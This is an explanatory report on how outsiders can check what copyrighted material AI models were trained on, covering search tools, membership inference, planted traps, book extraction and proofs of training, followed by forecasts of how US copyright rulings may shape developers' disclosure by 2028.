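Most leading developers only describe their training data. IBM lets auditors see its data, and discovery in lawsuits gives plaintiffs' experts similar access. An auditor with that access could report that a training set contains no files from the pirate library LibGen without publishing any of the data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes a searchable corpus for its OLMo models. Proofs of training, which would let a developer show that a model was trained on the data it claims, are still research prototypes.

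Outsiders who get only a vague description of the training data can also test the finished model for traces of a particular work, with little or no help from the developer. At best, such a test can show that a text was in the training data, so it can't confirm that a developer's list of sources is complete.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Publishing a corpus is useful only if people can search it. Infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections, uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the index, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary, and the program can count them without reading the whole text.

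The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace uses infini-gram to compare a chatbot's answer with everything its model trained on. The program finds the longest phrases in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data and keeps the rarest ones (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). It then fetches up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them by how closely they match the conversation. The training data for one OLMo model contained 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, and tracing an average answer took about 4.5 seconds on a single machine without graphics processors. The computing power needed for searches is therefore not what keeps other developers from offering a similar tool.

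When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found web pages with the same words, so a reader could judge how reliable those pages were. It also traced a line in a Tolkien-style story to a piece of fan fiction. A novelist could search for one of her own distinctive sentences in the same way, without a lawyer or the developer's permission.

OLMoTrace finds only exact matches, so it is good at finding copies but poor at finding paraphrases. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer, and a model can also learn from documents it never quotes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. It worked well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind another method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new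 name interrupted the match.

### Testing a model for one document

Membership inference is a way of trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as an attack on privacy.

The test relies on the fact that a model usually predicts text it has seen slightly better than text it hasn't. The simplest version measures the model's loss, which is high when the model predicts the text badly, and reports the text as training data if the loss is below some threshold. But a standard legal notice has a low loss in almost any model. Stronger versions therefore train reference models with and without the text, and calculate a ratio:

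T = Pr(this loss, if the model trained on the text) ÷ Pr(this loss, if it did not)

A large value of the test statistic T suggests that the text was in the training data. To use the result as evidence, an author also needs the false-positive rate, which is the chance that the test gives a positive result when the developer never used her book.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody outside the developer can know how often a test would wrongly conclude that a commercial model was trained on a particular book. Finding out would mean retraining the model many times without the book, and outsiders have neither the rest of the data nor the money. They also reject the usual shortcuts, such as comparing the disputed text with articles published after the model's training ended. Newer articles mention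 newer events, so the model would treat them differently even if it had never seen the disputed text.

Comparing a published book with its unpublished drafts fails to show whether a model was trained on the book, because publication also changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained without the novels would still give "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include Wikipedia and the fan sites.

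### What a controlled experiment found

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, could make the comparison that outsiders normally can't. The Allen Institute had published the training data for the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the order in which it was used, and intermediate versions of the model. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the training, adding one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The Institute's original run supplied a model trained on neither document from any pair.

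A single exposure had a measurable effect on the model. The researchers inserted one document from each of 4,832 pairs of new documents into the training data once, and in 85% of the pairs the model's predictions improved more for the inserted document than for its partner. But the effect was too small to identify individual documents reliably. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unused documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the used ones. If someone screened a million documents, of which 2,000 were in the training data, the test would flag about 76 of those and about 9,980 of the others, so more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false positives.

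The experiment also supports Zhang and colleagues' worry about comparisons. Training on scientific papers made similar papers outside the training data more predictable. This effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of training on a particular paper. A publisher that compared its journals with unrelated text could easily mistake this effect for evidence that the model was trained on those journals.

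More computing power does not make tests for training data reliable. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models of up to a billion parameters to run one of the strongest known tests. They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random unused one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and under normal training conditions the test never reached 0.7.

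Repetition helps much more. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model for two passes over half as much text, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Banaei and colleagues detected 79% of papers that the model had been trained on eight times, although that estimate is based on only about 100 pairs. Membership inference therefore works best for famous works that appear all over the web, whose owners are also the most likely to have other evidence.

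### Replies to the objection

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) and *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) both present tests that list suspected works and limit the expected share of wrong entries. If the limit is 5%, a list of 200 books should contain about ten mistakes at most, on average. Niu and colleagues divide each document into chunks and combine the evidence so that a few passages the model has memorized well still count. They then compare the document's score with the scores of documents known to be absent from the training data.

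Both guarantees assume that the comparison documents resemble the unused documents under test, which Zhang and colleagues say outsiders can't check. One of Niu and colleagues' four case studies treats 105 classic books published by 2021 as training data and 60 books published in 2023 as unused, so a test could do well just by telling old books from new ones. Their study of scientific papers is more convincing because the makers of the Pile had set aside papers from the same archive. The method also needs a small set of documents whose status is already known, perhaps because the developer has revealed it, so the reply works best where the developer cooperates.

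Testing a whole collection is more promising. Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that a developer had used a collection, at the usual 5% significance level. The number rose to 87 when the only reference was the published version of the model from before that stage of training. A newspaper with thousands of articles is therefore in a much better position than a novelist with one book. But the newspaper needs similar articles that were certainly not in the data, and adding more articles does not remove the effect of the model's training on other journalism. It also needs the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which a chatbot company doesn't have to provide.

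*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) found that a developer can also defeat these tests by paraphrasing text before training on it. Developers already have models rewrite documents for ordinary reasons, so a court could not assume that the paraphrasing was meant to hide anything.

### Planting text to find later

Zhang and colleagues offer a way round the problem of the false-positive rate. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article, hidden from human readers. If the developer used the article, its model should find that number more predictable than most others. If the developer did not, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. The chance of a false accusation is therefore at most

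k ÷ N

where N is the number of possible codes and k is the rank that counts as a match. With a billion codes, a real number among the top 1,000 would happen by luck once in a million times. Nobody has to retrain anything. The publisher must choose the code at random, though, and nobody may copy it elsewhere, or the model could learn it from another site.

The arithmetic limits false accusations, but the test can still miss a developer who did use the text. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted made-up sentences in documents, like the fictitious streets that mapmakers once added to catch copyists. They could not detect medium-length sentences even after repeating them 100 times. Longer sentences with many repetitions reached an AUC of 0.75. They call this reliable, but it means that a quarter of the time the test ranks a sentence the model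 never trained on above one it did.

Repeating a trap has a drawback, because developers routinely remove duplicate text. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests varying the wording of the copies so that ordinary filters miss them, but notes that a developer looking for traps could probably still remove them.

Another option is a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in the choice of words. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) detected one 73.4% of the time with a 1% false-positive rate, and calls this strong enough for court. The model had 7 billion parameters, and 10% of its training data carried the mark, a share no single owner could supply for a commercial model. A positive test also might not settle whether a developer used the data. If the chance was 1% beforehand, the test would raise it to about 43%.

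Planted text can protect only work that an owner publishes from now on, so it cannot help an author whose novel has been in Books3 since 2020.

### Recovering books from models

The most persuasive evidence comes from getting a model to reproduce a work. If the model writes out several hundred words of a novel exactly, chance is not a plausible explanation, and no estimate from reference models is needed.

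Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books they could recover from 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They counted a passage of 50 tokens, about 37 words, only if the model had at least a one-in-1,000 chance of completing it word for word. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025, and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words.

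| Book | Model | Share recovered | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 3.1 70B | 96.3% | Cooper and colleagues |
| *The Alchemist* | Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1% | Cooper and colleagues |
| *The Alchemist* | Qwen2.5 72B | 5.8% | Cooper and colleagues |
| *Beloved* | Llama 3.1 70B | 12.5% | Cooper and colleagues |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | Under 0.4% | Cooper and colleagues |
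| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Ahmed and colleagues |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | Ahmed and colleagues |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Grok 3 | 70.3% | Ahmed and colleagues |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Ahmed and colleagues |

Harry Potter is an extreme case. Most of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested had memorised very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3 on average, but it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Models tended to memorise popular books most, perhaps because so many websites quote them. Most attempts to extract the 11 books still in copyright from commercial models recovered 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of two of them. Ahmed and colleagues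 report each model's best run, and the settings differed between models, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies.

To check for false positives, Cooper and colleagues ran the same measurement on Phi-4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, and on Llama, using books published after it was trained. Almost the only passages they recovered were copyright notices and famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible.

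Another paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that models could reproduce 85–90% of some books after further training. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this figure is invalid because it counts matches of only five words, such as "two cups on the table". The researchers also generated about 100 times as much text as each book contains, which made chance matches more likely, and their prompts included detailed summaries of the passages. Cooper accepts that they also recovered some passages of hundreds of words. He wrote the note because people planning lawsuits had asked him about citing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. He isn't neutral, since he helped to develop stricter measures of memorisation, but a test that counts a common phrase as memorisation is clearly weak evidence.

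Failing to extract a book from a model is weak evidence that the developer didn't train on the book. Meta trained on Books3, which included Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, yet the model reproduced almost none of it. Successful extraction also doesn't show whether the model learned the text from a pirated file, a scanned paperback or hundreds of web pages, the distinction that mattered in *Bartz*. Authors need purchase records or download logs to find out, so discovery is more useful to them than any test of the model.

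### Proving which data produced a model

A developer that wants outsiders to believe its account could let an auditor check it against the training run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this a proof of training data. The developer gives the auditor a transcript containing the data in order, the code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The auditor then looks for signs of a fake:

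- **Retraining a sample.** The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data listed next, and sees whether the result is close to the following checkpoint. Small differences between chips mean that it never matches exactly.
- **Recent memory.** A model fits the data it has just seen unusually well, and the effect fades as training continues. Each checkpoint should therefore fit the data listed immediately before it best. This is cheap to check on a small sample of the data.
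- **Fixed randomness.** A dishonest developer could start a fake run from weights close to the finished model, or arrange the data to steer towards it. Committing in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data, rules this out.

In experiments on small models, these checks added as little as 1.3% to the computation used in the original training. But the auditor sees everything, so the developer has to trust it with valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues do not claim that their methods are provably secure, and say that a check using a practical amount of computation will almost certainly miss a change to a few documents. Books3 would make up only about 0.2% of a 10-trillion-token training set, so a developer that removed it from the transcript might well escape notice, even though copyright owners care most about this kind of omission.

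Cryptography could remove the need to trust an auditor. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data used. The developer would first publish a commitment, a short code that ties the developer to one exact dataset without disclosing its contents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme called ZkAudit, in which the developer proves that the committed data produced the committed model weights, and auditors can later request calculations on that data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests that AI companies could answer audit requests this way. For example, an auditor might ask how many documents came from a particular newspaper and receive a number with a proof that it is correct.

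The obstacle is the computation needed to prove how a model was trained. *zkDL* (2023) needed just under a second to prove each training step of a network with 10 million parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times larger, takes many steps and processes far more data in each. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls proving the full training of a large language model "prohibitively expensive" and instead proves how well a finished model scores on chosen text. This took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, counting only the operations the paper covered. The method is practical, but it doesn't show which data the developer used.

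A perfect proof could establish that a model was trained on a given set of files and nothing else. It would not establish that the data was lawful, because the developer might have downloaded those files from LibGen.

### Other reasons to look inside

Copyright owners are not the only people who need to know what was in a training set.

**Benchmark contamination.** OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data, but a software bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The public knows this only because OpenAI disclosed it. Wan and colleagues found that none of the companies they scored in 2025 adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests whose results they reported. If the training data were searchable, anyone could check whether it contained the test questions.

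Shokri and colleagues tested their attack on models trained on hospital discharge records. Being in such a dataset reveals that someone was in hospital, so a weak membership test helps protect these patients' privacy, while a fully searchable corpus would expose them. This is a reason to give a supervised auditor access to medical data instead of publishing it.

Anyone could download LAION-5B, a dataset of image links and captions. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that they had compared it with databases of known child sexual abuse material and confirmed more than 1,000 matches. Nothing in the dataset's published description had indicated the problem. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024. The private collections that companies use to train image generators may also contain such material, but outsiders cannot check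 them.

Access to training data can help outsiders explain a model's behaviour. An OLMo model correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. OLMoTrace found one step of its calculation, the number of ways to choose four things from ten, word for word in the data from the last stage of training. A researcher without the data could not have found this match, which suggests that the model may have recalled the step instead of working it out.

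### How legal shocks change what outsiders can check

A lawsuit over named datasets gives other developers a reason to stop naming theirs, as Meta did in 2023. This also weakens other ways of auditing training data, because they depend on developers' descriptions. Cooper and colleagues drew their 200 books from Books3 because Meta and others had said they used it, and Phi-4 was a useful comparison only because its developer had said what was left out of its training data. Without such statements, researchers can still recover text from a model, but it is much harder for them to tell how often their methods are wrong.

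A ruling that made unlicensed training unlawful could either help or hinder outsiders who want to check training data. Developers that switched to openly licensed text could publish all of it, as with the Common Pile, which was used to train the Comma models. Most companies would probably buy licences instead, which usually forbid them to share the text and often keep the terms secret. Their data would be more clearly lawful but harder to check. A company could still publish the rest of its training data, but an author who searched it and did not find her book could not conclude that the company hadn't used it. Licences could let an independent auditor inspect the text, and copyright owners have good reason to ask for this because an audit would also show whether the developer kept to the terms.

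Banaei and colleagues could run their experiment only because the Allen Institute publishes its training data, including ordinary copyrighted web pages. If a court held a non-profit liable for distributing such a corpus, the best evidence about how well audits work would become much harder to produce.

Discovery provides supervised access to a developer's training data, rather than just a description of it, but only to the plaintiffs' experts. Requirements to destroy files can permanently remove evidence. The *Bartz* settlement requires Anthropic to destroy its pirated downloads, and its public list covers only the works that qualified for payment. Authors whose books are not on the list may still want to know whether Anthropic had them. Once the files are gone, they will depend on whatever catalogue or court record survives. A settlement could solve this by requiring the company to publish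 a hash of each file before deleting it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and identical files have the same one. Anyone with a copy of the pirated file could then check for a match without the company keeping the book, though a copy that differed by one character would not match.

Preservation duties, by contrast, make developers keep evidence. A 2025 court order made OpenAI keep chat logs, which preserved a record of what ChatGPT had told its users but reduced the privacy of people who had deleted their conversations. Courts and regulators have paid less attention to checkpoints, random seeds and the order of the training data. Without these, an auditor can't replay any part of a training run, and a developer that deletes them can never prove its account of how it trained the model. Unlike chat logs, these records needn't contain anything about users, apart from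 whatever the model has memorised.

The finished model is evidence too. A court that ordered a developer to destroy an infringing model would also be destroying the best proof of what the model had memorised, unless the court kept a copy. Developers routinely dispose of this evidence when they retire old models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chatbot by the end of November 2025, less than three months after Ahmed and colleagues had recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter* from it.

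## Forecasts from the sampling comparison

Future copyright rulings will partly determine how much outsiders know about training data in 2028. The music industry's response to the sampling cases is the best-documented example of an industry reacting to such rulings, but it can support a forecast only where record labels and AI developers face similar choices.

### The case that AI is like sampling

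Mannis-Gardner expects AI music to gain acceptance the way sampling did. When she began clearing samples in the early 1990s, most people in the business thought sampling was theft, but they came to treat it as an art form after labels and publishers worked out how to license it. Developers might not have to negotiate song by song, because firms such as Tracklib already sell pre-cleared samples at a standard price.

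She also describes a model repeating what it learned. An ice-dancing pair at the 2026 Winter Olympics performed to an AI-generated song whose lyrics resembled Bon Jovi's, after dropping an earlier AI song that copied lines from the New Radicals. Such cases look like sampling, but they don't support her broader claim that AI can never produce anything new, since the models that Cooper and colleagues tested had memorised very little of most books.

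Kurtz (2024), in *Where Melodies Emerge from Algorithms*, reviews the law on sampling and proposes a compulsory licence. Under it, artists would receive a small payment, and developers could copy their songs without asking.

The comparison helps most with forecasting how companies handle legal risk. A few record labels decided what most of the industry could release, and a few developers train the models most people use. A handful of cautious legal departments can therefore change common practice before any court requires it. Warner had a clearance department before 1991, and AI developers were buying licences before any appeals court had ruled on training. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supports the developers, says developers are signing as many deals as possible to stave off lawsuits.

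Music producers and AI developers also find substitutes for practices that become legally risky. Producers replayed old songs instead of sampling them, and Anthropic bought and scanned books instead of downloading them.

### The case against

People who reject the comparison say that sampling and training give the audience different things. A producer who loops a James Brown record sells people the sound of James Brown. CCIA, which represents technology companies, argues in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) that a developer training on a novel copies it to extract statistical patterns and shows it to nobody.

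Law professor Pamela Samuelson makes a similar point in *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), a Silicon Flatirons conference transcript. She says earlier copying technologies let people enjoy whole works without paying, whereas training is closer to Google's scanning of millions of books, which the courts found to be fair use. Her view deserves more weight than CCIA's because her brief in the OpenAI litigation supports neither side.

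In Rosenblatt, Bridy and colleagues' *What's Past is Prologue* (2025), a panel discussion, Google copyright lawyer Annemarie Bridy compares AI with file sharing. She says that training is transformative, that AI helps people make new work, and that AI is a platform for thousands of uses, while file sharing had one. The range of uses also distinguishes AI from sampling, since people can use AI for tasks a sampler can't do, such as writing legal briefs. But hip-hop producers also made new work with samples, so helping people make new work doesn't distinguish the two.

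The argument about audiences is weaker when a model reproduces what it copied, as with the song lyrics in Munich. The Third Circuit also found that Ross infringed even though its customers never saw a headnote. But the argument applies well to a general-purpose chatbot that rarely repeats its sources, and it makes sampling a poor guide to how judges will decide the pending cases.

### Scale, borders and silence

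The song with the most samples in McLeish's set had 23. The publishers suing OpenAI in New York are suing over 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If each work qualified for the statutory minimum of $750 in damages, OpenAI would owe $8.1 billion.

One refusal could stop the release of a record built around a loop, but AI models train on so many works that losing one author's makes almost no difference. Developers can ignore almost any single owner but not all the owners of a kind of work, so large catalogues and collectives have more bargaining power in AI than they did in hip-hop.

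Labels had to consider the strictest American court, but a developer can train in one country and sell in another. Some courts may not let developers avoid liability this way. On 31 July 2026, the Munich court that had ruled against OpenAI found that Suno's models infringed six compositions. The court applied US law to the training copies made in the United States and rejected fair use, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026). The judgment is not final and does not bind American courts.

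Governments had little reason to care whether rappers could sample songs, but they do care about AI. Rijo reports that the US government is among those backing fair use in the OpenAI case. In Britain, 88% of respondents who answered a copyright consultation through its website wanted licensing as the default, and 3% wanted the opt-out that ministers preferred (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026, *Dream Machine*). Respondents chose to take part, so these figures don't measure public opinion. The government later dropped its preference for the opt-out.

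Whoever loses in court is likely to ask legislators for a different answer. Samuelson recalls that Congress settled a dispute over digital audio tape in 1992 by allowing private copying and putting a levy on the machines and tapes, with the money going to copyright owners. The computer industry successfully lobbied to exclude hard drives, and people copied music on computers instead.

For disclosure, the main difference between sampling and AI training is that listeners can hear a sample but not training data. In a filing that Stober and Dornis quote, Suno told a court that it was fair use to copy music in a process "invisible to the public". Song credits listed licensed samples, and fans could list the uncleared ones. A label that feared a lawsuit had to change the record, while a developer can change its training set or keep it without disclosing it. The history of sampling is therefore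 a fair guide to which material AI companies stop using, but a poor guide to what they publish about their data.

### What privacy law did to apps

Companies also use personal data out of public view, and economists have measured what happened when the EU restricted that use. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

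*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. When the GDPR took effect, over a third of the available apps disappeared and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%. The remaining apps intruded less on privacy, although that partly continued an older trend.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, object that Google was clearing old and low-quality apps out of its store at the same time. Apple's store, where GDPR also applied, lost about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters, after a similar earlier decline. The estimate of a third is therefore an unreliable measure of the law's effect. The first study's survey of 650 German developers is better evidence that the law had some effect. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven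 had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had already left the business.

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a cloud-computing provider and found that, after GDPR took effect, EU firms cut their data storage by 26% and their processing by 15% relative to similar US firms. They estimate that the law acted like a 22% rise in the cost of data but raised total production costs by only 0.1–0.6%, because firms spend much more on computing than on data.

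AI developers spend heavily on computing, so a moderate rise in the price of text should change what they train on more than how many models they build. The comparison with firms that hold customer records is loose, because most firms can delete records they don't need, while a developer that drops good text may get a worse model.

A restriction can also push companies towards other data. In 2021, Apple began limiting how apps track users. PPC Land reports that the economist Reinhold Kesler followed 580,000 apps for four years and found that data collection increased, with no shift towards charging for products, which many people had expected. An AI developer that loses access to books may turn to its customers' chats before it pays for licences.

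### What the Cablevision ruling did to investment

A ruling can also reduce the legal risk of copying. In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that would keep customers' recordings on its own servers. Television and film companies sued and won at first. In August 2008 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the system did not infringe. The decision reassured investors in cloud computing companies, which also store customers' copyrighted files on their servers.

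*Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) compares venture capital (investment in young companies) in the United States and Europe before and after the ruling. It estimates that the ruling, together with French and German rulings that went the other way, led to between $728 million and about $1.3 billion of extra investment in US cloud companies over two and a half years. Within Europe, investment in cloud companies fell in France and Germany relative to other countries.

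American cloud companies may have had other advantages in those years, but the increase was concentrated in the places and sectors the ruling affected most. CCIA, the trade group now supporting OpenAI, helped pay for the study.

The Second Circuit's decision bound only the trial courts beneath it, but it influenced investors across the country. Investors told the researchers that start-ups could not realistically buy licences, because the rights were complicated and their owners distrusted start-ups. The Supreme Court's 2014 ruling against Aereo, a service that streamed broadcast television, then revived much of the uncertainty.

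For AI, the study suggests that legal clarity matters most to new companies. Anthropic grew very quickly while the law on training was unsettled, so a company can evidently become a market leader without first getting a favourable ruling. Lerner and Rafert measured investment, so their results can't show whether companies became more open about the works they used.

### Five outcomes for US law

The table gives rough probabilities for the state of US law at the end of 2028, and the behaviour to expect under each outcome.

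| Outcome | Probability | Curation | Internal records | Publication | Auditability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Courts penalise only piracy | 20% | Bought books replace pirated ones; web scraping continues | More proof of purchase | Little change | Little change |
| (b) Training is fair use unless a licensing market exists | 15% | Licences for news, music and scholarship; unlicensed use of the rest | A licence file for each paid source | More deal announcements, few details | Private audits by licensors |
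| (c) Training needs a licence | 5% | Smaller sets of licensed, open, commissioned and synthetic material | Rights records for every source | Some developers advertise their catalogues | Good for open models, private for the rest |
| (d) The law protects training broadly | 10% | Wider copying; licences mainly for fresh material | Fewer rights records | Slightly more | Better for open research models |
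| (e) Rulings stay mixed | 50% | Fewer pirated sources; licences from owners likely to sue | More, often through lawyers | No better than in 2026 | Mainly through lawsuits |

### If rulings stay mixed

Mixed rulings are the most likely outcome because courts are slow. Rosenblatt found that the law took at least 11 years to settle around each new technology that disrupted recorded music. Counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the same delay would last until at least late 2033. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) sees judges converging on the view that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, but disagreeing sharply about other issues.

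The court calendars are consistent with this. In February 2026, the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) listed upcoming fair use motions involving Suno, OpenAI, Mosaic, Stability AI and NVIDIA. Most had already been postponed at least once. Judge Lee's hearing on song lyrics later moved from July to October. The Third Circuit took more than a year and a half to rule on *Ross* after the trial judge's decision. If Judge Stein ruled in the OpenAI case in spring 2027, an appeal at that pace would end in late 2028.

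Sag, in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, notes that Stein's ruling will be the first on this question in the Second Circuit and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims. Stein must follow Second Circuit precedents that include the Google Books decision, which supports developers, and a 1994 photocopying decision, which supports owners who claim lost licence fees. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that he also has 56 outside briefs. In one of them, the Wikimedia Foundation argues that training was probably fair use but that reproducing web pages in ChatGPT's answers probably was not.

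While rulings conflict, large developers will probably plan for the strictest court that might hear a case, as record labels did after *Bridgeport*. They will avoid shadow libraries, license from owners who can afford to sue, and keep scraping everyone else's work. They will keep more records but have lawyers handle the sensitive questions. Naming sources will remain risky because a plaintiff can choose the court least friendly to the defendant.

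Confidence in this forecast is about 80%, because it mostly assumes that developers will keep doing what they already do. It would be wrong if the average data acquisition score for OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google rose from 25% in 2025 to more than 50% in a comparable Transparency Index by the end of 2028.

### If courts penalise only piracy

Under this forecast, Judge Alsup's reasoning in *Bartz* would become the general rule. It already has a public price, and courts could adopt it without stopping anyone from building models. But no appeals court has reviewed it, and none will review the *Kadrey* ruling soon either. Contreras (2026), a law professor, notes that *Kadrey* had no immediate appeal and that its other issues had yet to go to trial.

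Developers would buy books instead of licensing them, and would keep the invoices. What they publish about their training data would hardly change, since Anthropic kept even its lawful book-scanning programme secret, and testing a model still wouldn't reveal where its books came from.

The forecast about book sources has about an 80% chance of being right, because Anthropic made this switch under much weaker legal pressure. It would be wrong if court records showed by the end of 2028 that, after Anthropic's settlement, a leading developer had gone back to downloading from shadow libraries.

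### If a licensing market defeats fair use

The Third Circuit has counted a developing market for training data against a developer. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) regards the decision as a warning to companies like OpenAI. The Second Circuit's photocopying precedent makes a similar result possible in New York. The main obstacle to that result is the circularity objection, which Samuelson says courts have recognised.

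How developers collect data would then depend on the type of work. They would license professional news, commercial music and academic publishing, or do without them. They would keep scraping forums and personal sites, whose owners have no organised way to sell. Because each licence strengthens the case for requiring another, developers would try to describe their contracts as payment for fresh articles or technical access.

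Licensors would want to check how developers used their work. In *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency*, Rozansky recommends that artists insist on auditable records. The public would rarely see the results of such audits. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* notes that the labels' 2025 agreements with AI music companies did not come with an independent audit of the whole training set.

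Confidence in this forecast is only about 60%, because developers might avoid many licences by using rewritten or synthetic text. The forecast would be wrong if courts adopted this rule and most new news deals at the end of 2028 still left out training rights.

### If training needs a licence

A general licence requirement is the least likely outcome. Most judges who have ruled on training a general-purpose model in the United States have found it highly transformative, and the US government supports fair use. Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution is the most plausible route to such a requirement, but plaintiffs still have to prove the harm.

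The history of music sampling suggests that developers would use fewer sources more heavily, relying on large catalogues, open text, commissioned writing and their own customers' data. Small companies would suffer most, as the investors in Lerner and Rafert's study would have predicted. Ross, for example, shut down its service in 2021 because of the cost of being sued, five years before it lost its appeal (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*).

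Developers would have to keep internal records that connect every source to a permission. Developers of open models could publish their whole corpus, but commercial developers' contracts would forbid it.

This forecast is only about 50% likely to be right, because Congress might replace the requirement with a levy, as it did for audio tape. The forecast would also be wrong if an appeals court imposed the requirement and, by the end of 2028, the leading developers had neither signed licences for whole catalogues nor retrained or withdrawn any model.

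### If the law protects training broadly

The Supreme Court or Congress would probably have to act for this to happen by 2028, and the source of the copies would have to matter little. The US government's support makes this more plausible than a general licence requirement, but defending pirated downloads would be unattractive to legislators.

Developers would copy more widely and stop buying licences whose main purpose was to avoid lawsuits. They would still pay for current news and paywalled material, probably at lower prices because a stronger fair use defence would give them more bargaining power. They would keep fewer rights records, except where EU law requires them.

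This outcome would also test why developers stopped naming their sources. If they stopped because they feared copyright owners, names should reappear. Few names will probably reappear (about 70% confidence), because competition would remain and no company would gain much by disclosing first. This forecast would be wrong if two of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta named their datasets by the end of 2028 as fully as Meta did for the first Llama. Universities and non-profits could publish searchable corpora with less fear of takedowns, which would improve research on auditing.

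### Adding a disclosure duty

The effects of a disclosure duty depend on how specific it is. Developers can answer the EU's form in general terms, but a stricter law could require them to name each source.

| Outcome | With a general form like the EU's | With a duty to name each source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Only piracy penalised | "Purchased books" appears as a category | Book buyers can comply cheaply; users of pirated files have to replace them |
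| (b) Licensing market defeats fair use | Types of content, without the owners' names | News and music owners find unlicensed use; developers name unmarketed sources more freely |
| (c) Training needs a licence | Developers say that their data is licensed | Licensing often becomes cheaper than copying; so does lying |
| (d) Training broadly protected | Somewhat fuller answers | Names reappear, and companies sue to protect trade secrets |
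| (e) Rulings stay mixed | Little change | Developers drop doubtful sources, and more owners sue |

A duty to name sources would affect curation most where copying is or might be unlawful. In the earlier cost example, a $5,000 licence is worth buying once damages reach about $16,700 per book. If the duty made discovery of the copying certain, that threshold would fall to $5,000. Where training is lawful, the duty would change what developers publish much more than what they collect.

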